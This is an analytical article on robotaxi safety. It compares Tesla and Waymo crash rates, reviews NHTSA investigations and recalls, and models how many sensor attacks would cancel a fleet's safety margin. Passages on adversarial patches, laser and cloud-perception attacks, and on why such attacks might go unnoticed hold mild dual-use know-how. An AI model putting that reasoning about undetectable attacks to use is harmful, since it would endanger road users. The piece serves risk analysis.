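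The post puts the driverless cars' mileage at nearly two million miles up to September but doesn't show where that figure comes from. If it is right, the cars crashed about 12 times per million miles, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 18. Scanlon and colleagues estimated 8.9 or 19.8 crashes of all severities per million miles for human drivers, depending on the correction for unreported crashes. Tesla's driverless cars could therefore be somewhat worse than human drivers or clearly better.

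Tesla's camera-only cars appear to crash more often than Waymo's. Waymo's driverless cars had about 7.4 crashes per million miles before the insurance institute's researchers sorted them by severity, at a time when companies also had to report crashes with lighter damage. But the two fleets drove in different places, and the comparison depends on Tesla's unconfirmed mileage.

Injury crashes look better for Tesla. Motorhead mentions one among the 24 driverless crashes, and it put someone in hospital. One injury crash in two million miles is 0.5 per million, with an interval from almost zero to 2.8. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin, where Tesla's service began, is higher, at 3.25 per million. But a second injury crash would raise the upper limit of Tesla's interval to 3.6, above that benchmark.

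Such a change is quite possible, because companies can amend their reports. Fortune (2026) describes a July 2025 crash in which a Tesla robotaxi turned right into an SUV at 2 mph. Tesla first reported property damage only and later added that someone had gone to hospital.

According to the same article, human drivers are four times safer than the robotaxis by Tesla's own metrics. But those metrics leave out collisions that change a car's speed by less than 8 km/h, which the federal reports include. A crash at 2 mph (about 3 km/h) would probably fall below Tesla's threshold, so the comparison is stricter on the robotaxis than on human drivers.

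In five of the 43 crashes, according to Motorhead, a remote operator was steering, and in four of those the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 include no crash with a remote operator steering. The five crashes show that Tesla's service relies on remote driving in some situations its software cannot handle, but they are weak evidence of how well the cameras perceive the road at the moment of impact.

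Two other official matters are unrelated to the choice of sensors. In September 2026, an inquiry began into how Tesla certified that its Cybercab meets federal vehicle standards. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported that in October NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000 cars, drive too fast near schools. Adding lidar would not fix the alleged speeding, because lidar cannot read a speed limit.

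### Can the cameras tell when they are blinded?

A third investigation concerns whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded the camera images and warns the driver, as it is supposed to. NHTSA suspects that it often fails to.

NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 after four reported crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected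 it.

A blinded camera is much less dangerous if the car recognises the problem in time to slow down or hand over to the driver. These crashes suggest that the cameras missed the obstacle and the software also failed to detect that the image was unreliable, so the driver had no reason to step in. A driverless car has no driver to hand over to, so it would have to slow down on its own.

Tesla started work on an update to the system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said in 2025 that a new way of processing the raw camera signal had eliminated the problem with glare. In March, NHTSA still did not know which cars had the update, and it listed six more recent incidents to examine. It also believes it may not know about some crashes, because gaps in Tesla's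 data made them hard to identify.

In July 2026 the regulator sent Tesla 24 further questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks how Tesla reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether that made the software miss more real hazards. In August, NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer the question about braking in full. The analysis was still open then, and NHTSA had not found a defect.

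Nine crashes are very few compared with the billions of miles people have driven with FSD, so the case doesn't overturn Tesla's overall figures. But it identifies a specific weakness that an average may not show. It also supports adding a second kind of sensor more than it supports adding lidar in particular, because fog and dust impair lidar but have little effect on radar. Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system, but the title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

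### The painted wall

The best-known test of the same weakness appeared in a YouTube video in March 2025. Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, built a wall across a road and covered it with a picture of the road continuing. A Tesla Model Y on Autopilot drove through it, while a Lexus fitted with lidar stopped. The Tesla also hit a child-sized dummy in thick artificial fog and under heavy sprayed water, and the Lexus stopped both times. Both cars stopped when the dummy stood in front of bright lights.

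The painted wall is in effect a hiding attack. Like a projected pedestrian, it exploits the lack of depth in a single camera image. A lidar pulse bounces off the wall regardless of what is painted on it.

The video is weak evidence about camera-only cars in general. Rober tested Autopilot instead of the more capable FSD, and the video shows single demonstrations rather than a failure rate over many runs. The lidar maker Luminar supplied the rival car, which also had different braking software. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the wall test with FSD. An older Model Y failed to stop, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware and software stopped.

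Both of Paul's cars relied on cameras, so cameras can sometimes detect the wall. As a car approaches, a flat picture shifts differently from a real road, and its edges and shadows also show that it is flat. Software can learn to use those cues, while lidar measures the distance directly.

### The best case for cameras alone

Comparisons with hand-driven Teslas support Tesla's approach better than the ninefold claim does. Teslas using FSD had fewer major collisions on all four types of road. Their emergency braking also came on 74–84% less often, which suggests fewer near misses, though drivers may sometimes have taken over before it came on. FSD also did better in early European figures. EVWire (2026) reports no collisions in 26 million highway miles with FSD in five countries between April and July 2026. Hand-driven Teslas had 88 in 267 million miles. At that rate, FSD would have had eight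 or nine.

The software has also improved while the sensors stayed the same. On busier urban streets, major collisions per mile fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025 in cars with Hardware 4. Manually driven Teslas showed no comparable fall.

Scale is the strongest part of the case for camera-only cars. Cameras are cheap enough to put in every car, and customers drove 1.9 billion miles with FSD in those ten months, about seven times as far as Waymo's driverless fleet has ever driven. If FSD caused the whole matched difference, it prevented about 370 major collisions in that time. Waymo's much larger percentage reduction amounts to about 357 fewer airbag crashes over its entire driverless record. The two counts define crashes differently, but they show how a modest percentage reduction across millions of cars can prevent as many crashes as a large one across a few thousand.

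This argument supports camera-based driver assistance supervised by an attentive human. It does not yet extend to cars without that supervision, for which the evidence is 24 crashes and an unconfirmed mileage figure.

### How much does the missing lidar matter?

Off highways, Tesla's cars had 0.34 major collisions per million miles with FSD on. Waymo's driverless cars had 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles on city streets. Waymo's figure includes crashes where an airbag deployed in any vehicle involved, while Tesla's includes only those where restraints deployed in the Tesla. Waymo's cars also had no driver to correct mistakes, so they are probably safer in city traffic than Tesla's software would be alone.

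That doesn't mean lidar is the reason, because Waymo also has radar, detailed maps, different software, a limited service area and its own remote staff. Cruise's cars had lidar too, and one dragged a pedestrian. Waymo's own cars have passed stopped school buses and entered closed roads despite having lidar, probably because of how the software responded to what the sensors had picked up.

To isolate the effect of lidar, a company would have to run two versions of the same car in the same area, one with lidar and one without, and assign trips to them at random. Replaying recorded drives with the lidar data removed would be much cheaper, but it would underestimate camera-only cars unless engineers retrained the software, because a network that has learned to rely on both sensors will do worse without lidar than a network designed for cameras alone.

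Tesla may already have the data closest to such a comparison, because it kept making the same models for the same market after it dropped radar. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any tests of the system in poor visibility from before and after that change, and for comparisons between versions. The results would concern radar rather than lidar, but they could show what, if anything, Tesla's cars lost when they began to rely on cameras alone.

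## Could attacks cancel the safety gain?

Crash rates and attacks can go into one calculation. Suppose human drivers have *h* serious crashes per million miles, an automated fleet has *a*, and attacks add *q* more. The fleet stays safer than human drivers as long as:

> q < h − a

Waymo reports 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles for human drivers, and 0.01 for its own cars up to June 2026. To cancel this gain of 0.20, attacks would have to cause one extra serious crash every 5 million miles.

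The table repeats the calculation for other crashes and for an imaginary fleet that is only 10% safer than human drivers. The last column assumes a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, which is Waymo's current pace according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

| Fleet and type of crash | Humans (h) | Fleet (a) | Margin (h − a) | Break-even: one extra crash every | Break-even: extra crashes a week |
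|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 5 million miles | 0.8 |
| Waymo, any airbag | 1.61 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 760,000 miles | 5.3 |
| Waymo, any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 3.10 | 320,000 miles | 12.4 |
| 10% safer, serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.189 | 0.021 | 48 million miles | 0.08 |
| 10% safer, any injury | 3.77 | 3.39 | 0.38 | 2.7 million miles | 1.5 |

For serious crashes, the 10% safer fleet has about a tenth of Waymo's safety margin over human drivers. The same rate of crashes caused by attacks could make that fleet more dangerous than the drivers it replaced while leaving Waymo's cars much safer than human drivers.

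The margin also depends on how often human drivers crash. It is 0.37 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 0.09 in Phoenix, where people crash less. If attacks added 0.15, Waymo's cars would still be safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix. An error in the human benchmark would also change the margin. Using the insurance institute's much lower injury rate for San Francisco reduces the overall margin for injury crashes from 3.10 to about 1.45.

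Waymo's current crash rate already includes any crashes caused by attacks, because the company counts crashes regardless of cause. Even if attackers had caused all three of its serious crashes, the reported safety gain would be the same. So *q* stands only for attacks beyond those that have already happened. The exception is an attack that causes a crash between other vehicles, because Waymo's rate leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car.

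Nobody can compute a margin for Tesla's driverless cars, Zoox, the Chinese operators or Waymo's freeway driving, because there is no reliable value of *a* for any of them. For Tesla's supervised cars, the matched comparison with hand-driven Teslas gives a margin of about 0.19 major collisions per million miles, but this is the margin for the software and the driver together.

### How many attacks would it take?

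Most attacks would not injure anyone, so attacks would have to be far more frequent than the crashes in the table:

> q = attacked passes per million miles × chance that a pass ends in a serious crash

An attacked pass means one car driving past one doctored sign, or through the beam of one laser. As an invented example, suppose a patch always makes the car run a stop sign, another road user is in the way one time in ten, and one in ten of those cases causes a serious injury. Each attacked pass would then have a 1% chance of causing a serious injury, so cancelling Waymo's safety gain would take 20 attacked passes per million miles, or 80 a week.

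Published hiding patches had an overall success rate of 6.67% on four commercial cars. At that rate, cancelling Waymo's safety gain would take about 1,200 attacked passes a week. For a fleet of the same size that was only 10% safer than human drivers, cancelling the gain would take about 130 a week, or 8 if the patch always worked.

If 12 robotaxis a day drove past a sign with a patch that always worked, that would produce 84 attacked passes a week. But after a crash, the operator would have the car's recordings and a good reason to inspect the sign. If each sign caused one serious crash before someone removed it, attackers would need to put a working patch on another sign about every nine days to cancel the safety gain.

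### What people have done to robotaxis

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone outside a research team using a patch, projector or laser to fool the sensors of a car in public use. The lack of reports is weak evidence that it has never happened, because an attack with light leaves no physical trace, and an operator who finds a missed sign in the car's logs might mistake it for an ordinary error. Still, there were only three serious crashes from all causes in 271 million miles, so few hidden attacks, if any, could have seriously hurt people.

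People do interfere with robotaxis in simpler ways. In 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people to stop driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Fortune (2024) reports that the group did this before a vote on letting robotaxi services expand. In February 2024, a crowd in the city destroyed an empty Waymo. It was unclear whether the crowd was hostile to robotaxis or a celebration had got out of hand.

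A man in Denver has surrounded Waymos with traffic cones and thrown eggs at them. Police believe he has egged the cars about 30 times since Waymo began offering rides there in September 2026, sometimes blocking them with a Toyota. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, explains that he uses cones because the cars' software treats them as marking areas it must not enter. The Toyota belongs to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor, so he may see robotaxis as a threat to his living. Prosecutors said they did not believe a crime had occurred, since the eggs did no damage, but officials are still looking for a legal way to stop him.

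The cone is the closest of these methods to a sensor attack. The car detects the cone correctly but misinterprets it. A human driver would see who had put it there, and could get out and move it.

People can disrupt a self-driving service without tampering with its cars. At dusk one day in July 2025, 50 people on a dead-end street in San Francisco all ordered a Waymo at once. None of them got in, and each paid a $5 charge, according to SFist (2025). Waymo disabled rides until the next morning, according to *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (Hong, 2026). The group interrupted the service for a total of $250, while no published sensor attack has been shown to affect it.

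A fleet can also block traffic without an attacker. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymos in San Francisco ran out of charge and held up traffic on 4 July 2026, and that one drove over a lit firework and caught fire.

The people behind these incidents seem to have had different motives, such as influencing a vote, protecting their jobs or getting attention. They stopped cars, damaged them or wasted the company's time. None is reported to have tried to make a robotaxi hit someone. Stopping a robotaxi is also much easier than making it crash, because engineers design it to stop when it is unsure.

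Stopping a car can still put people in danger. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes vandalism that left a passenger "helpless and in grave danger" inside a Waymo. A human driver might have driven away. An assault on someone in a stationary car is not a crash, so neither *q* nor Waymo's safety figures would include it.

### Why choose a patch or a laser?

Someone who wants to injure people on the road has easier options than computing an adversarial patch. They could pull down a stop sign, leave an object in a fast lane or drop one from a bridge. These methods need no knowledge of neural networks, and they endanger human drivers as well as automated cars.

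Sabotage of that kind does not reduce the safety gain. If it adds *s* crashes per million miles to both sides, the margin stays the same:

> (h + s) − (a + s) = h − a

Only attacks that do more harm to automated cars than to human drivers reduce the safety gain. Some sabotage might even do less harm to a robotaxi. If someone removes a stop sign, a robotaxi whose map includes the sign may still stop, while a driver new to the area drives through.

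A sensor attack has two advantages over ordinary sabotage for an attacker. It can target automated cars alone, which might appeal to someone who wants to discredit one company without hurting other drivers. It may also go unnoticed, because human drivers would soon report a missing stop sign but have no reason to report a patch that looks like graffiti. Both could help an extortionist, since the threat would fall on a company that can pay and the next altered sign would be hard to find.

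An attacker who wants to kill a particular passenger gains much less. The roadside lidar attack hid a pedestrian from a car, but it would harm the passenger only if the hidden object was heavy enough to stop a car. The attack also needed a tracking device 10 metres from the pedestrian, and someone who can get that close to a target usually has simpler weapons.

Criminals who want to affect many cars would probably attack computers instead of sensors. Hong reports that security experts also think attackers are more likely to target the systems around a robotaxi than to take over its steering. The main expert in the article, Louay Abdelkader, works for QNX, which supplies vehicle software and benefits when carmakers spend more on security. But the mass ride request fits his view, because it exploited the booking system and didn't interfere with the cars' perception.

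The estimate that *q* is close to zero describes the period up to now, and it could change within a year if attackers' motives or tools change. Robotaxis now operate in many more cities, so more people have a reason to resent them. Abdelkader argues that AI has greatly shortened the time it takes to find and exploit a weakness. He was talking about software intrusion, but an attacker could use the same tools to design patches.

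### One flaw in every car

An average crash rate may not reveal a danger that is rare but affects every car at once. Suppose one flaw causes one serious crash every year, while another has a 1% chance each year of causing 100. Both average one crash a year. But there is about a 90% chance that the second flaw will cause no crashes in ten years, in which case the crash record would contain no evidence of it.

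Human drivers make many of the same mistakes, but they don't all start making a new one at the same time, as cars that run the same software can. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars have about 42 fewer serious crashes a year than human drivers would have over the same distance. The company had 4,488 cars in November 2026, so a single event that caused serious crashes in 1% of them, or about 45 cars, would cancel roughly a year's gain.

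Waymo's recalls show that many cars can share the same flaw. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded section of road. The recall that followed covered 3,791 cars with two generations of the driving system, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026). On faster roads, the cars might slow down after detecting a flooded lane but still drive into it instead of stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

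The recall over freeway construction zones involved perception as well as planning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. ABC11's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that every recalled car had the flaw.

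Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from driving on the state's freeways without a human driver. The department called this driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market.

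Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, contrasts the ban with the company's low crash rates. The two are compatible, because the published rates don't cover freeways and a regulator doesn't have to wait for deaths before acting on a fault it has seen in several cars.

Shared software also makes repairs faster. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, every car affected by the flooding flaw had an interim update by 20 April, the day of the incident. A bad habit shared by thousands of human drivers can't be corrected in a day. But a fast repair can be incomplete, as the repeated problems with school buses and construction zones show.

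### What a mass hack could do

The worst correlated failure would be an intruder disabling or misdirecting many cars at once. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) simulated a version of this in which hacked cars, chosen at random, stop on a three-lane road and the others try to get round them. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of simulations across the traffic densities and shares of hacked cars tested.

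Ordinary jams build up gradually as cars queue behind an obstacle. Here the road closed at once, because some of the stopped cars happened to stand side by side across all the lanes. For a road with two lanes in one direction, the paper's formula for the chance of this becomes:

> P(blocked) = 1 − (1 − p)^(n²), where p = (s / L) × (2 − s / L)

*L* is the length of the road, *n* is the number of stopped cars in each lane, and *s* is the smallest gap that lets another car weave between two stopped ones, which the researchers set at 14 metres. *p* is the chance that a given stopped car in the left lane and one in the right are too close together for another car to pass between them. On a one-kilometre road, *p* is about 2.8%. Six stopped cars in each lane make 36 pairs with one car from each lane, so the chance that at least one pair blocks the road is about 64%.

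Vivek and colleagues then applied the general formula to every street in Manhattan. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces, and many junctions lost access to hospitals and fire stations. Each of the four largest carmakers accounted for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. If hackers disabled all of one maker's cars at rush hour, the chance of this breakdown would be above 40%, and if they disabled two makers' cars, it would be above 95%.

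The study models blocked roads, so it gives no number of crashes to put into *q*. Its predictions also couldn't be checked against a real event, because no one had carried out a hack on that scale. The hacked cars in the study are internet-connected vehicles in general, many driven by people, so much of the danger comes from connecting cars to a network and would remain if people did all the driving.

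Today's robotaxi fleets are too small to cause that kind of breakdown across a large city. In the simulations, Manhattan's road network as a whole stayed connected with about 2,500 cars disabled, and Waymo has fewer than twice that many across all its cities. But a hack of that size could still paralyse one district. In one run, 2,500 stopped cars happened to block more than 70% of the roads in the area just south of Central Park.

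Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing cars among separate communication networks. If a city had 20 networks, each serving 5% of its connected cars, a hacker who broke into one would have less than a 10% chance of fragmenting the city's road network. However, a company could no longer send the same software fix to every car through a single channel.

### Why a roadside attack spreads more slowly

A compromised software update can reach a whole fleet, but a printed patch or a laser affects only the cars that pass it. A patch that fools one Waymo will probably fool others with the same software, so the attacker has to design it only once, but someone still has to print and place every copy. Because the cars pass at different times, the operator can learn from the first incident and warn the rest of the fleet or route it around the location.

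Publishing a working pattern online would weaken this protection, because hundreds of strangers could put up copies on the same day. But they would have to do it in person, often in view of the cars' cameras, so most could be caught. Most people who put a cone on a robotaxi would also probably hesitate to do something that might kill a pedestrian.

Moving perception off the car would remove the difference between the two kinds of attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) tested a small robot that sent its camera images to a remote server, which detected objects and sent back steering commands. Faint changes to the images on the server cut the share of objects it detected from 68% to 15%. Delay alone was also dangerous, as the robot stopped at all three stop signs with 100 milliseconds of added delay but ran all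 three with 250 milliseconds. The researchers tested only one robot, but if a fleet shared such a server, a single intruder could impair object detection for every car.

### Deploying cars that are only slightly safer

The small margin of a 10% safer fleet matters because there is a well-known argument for putting such cars on the road early. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made it in a RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*. RAND summarises the report in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). Kalra and Groves modelled American road deaths in 500 possible futures, varying how fast the cars improve, how quickly people adopt them and how much people drive.

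In one example, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and drive 80% of all miles by 2060. By 2070 they save 1.1 million lives. If regulators instead hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, people adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

In nearly all the short-term conditions and all the long-term conditions the researchers explored, releasing cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

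The case for deploying early depends on the assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more miles in more places. If they do, each year of delay leads to more deaths, both from that year's crashes and because the cars learn more slowly. Waymo's record makes the choice between deploying early and waiting look less stark than it did in 2017. The company achieved a large reduction in crashes with a few thousand cars in selected areas, without first selling the public millions of cars that were barely better than average. Kalra's husband had co-founded the self-driving company Nuro. RAND says this did not influence the report, which went through peer review.

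The two futures differ by 520,000 lives over 50 years, or about 10,400 a year. Attacks could directly make early deployment the worse option only if they caused more than that many additional deaths a year, on average.

Attacks could have a much larger indirect effect, through lost trust, than a direct one. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash, even one involving a fairly safe car, "could grind the industry to a halt". She concluded that the cars should probably be released when they are somewhere between slightly safer than the average human driver and nearly perfect.

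Suspending a robotaxi service after an attack could do far more harm than the attack itself. Based on Waymo's figures, if an attack injured one person and regulators then suspended the service for a year, human drivers covering the same miles would have about 42 more serious crashes than the robotaxis would have had. Cruise stopped all its driverless operations in the month that one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, although no attack was involved.

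Suspending a service can still be right after a successful attack, because nobody knows how many more will follow, so the old crash rate is no longer a reliable guide to the next month. A narrow restriction gives up less of the safety gain than a general one. California's order barred driverless Waymos from freeways, where their safety was in doubt, but let them keep driving on the city streets where there is good evidence that they are safe.

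One could also object that injuries from attacks should not be counted together with injuries from accidents. The victim of an attack is wronged as well as injured. The company chose to put a car on the road that strangers could use to harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as pedestrians. Attackers also adapt, so accepting a certain level of harm may encourage more attacks.

These points support strict duties on companies to defend their cars, compensate victims and respond quickly to new attacks. They are a much weaker reason to keep a more dangerous driver at the wheel. Many victims of human drivers were also wronged, by someone who was drunk or speeding, and they did not agree to that risk either. If deliberate injuries counted twice as much as others, Waymo could have one attack-caused serious crash every 10 million miles, rather than every 5 million, before losing its safety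 advantage. With the same weighting, a fleet only 10% safer than human drivers could have just one about every 95 million miles.
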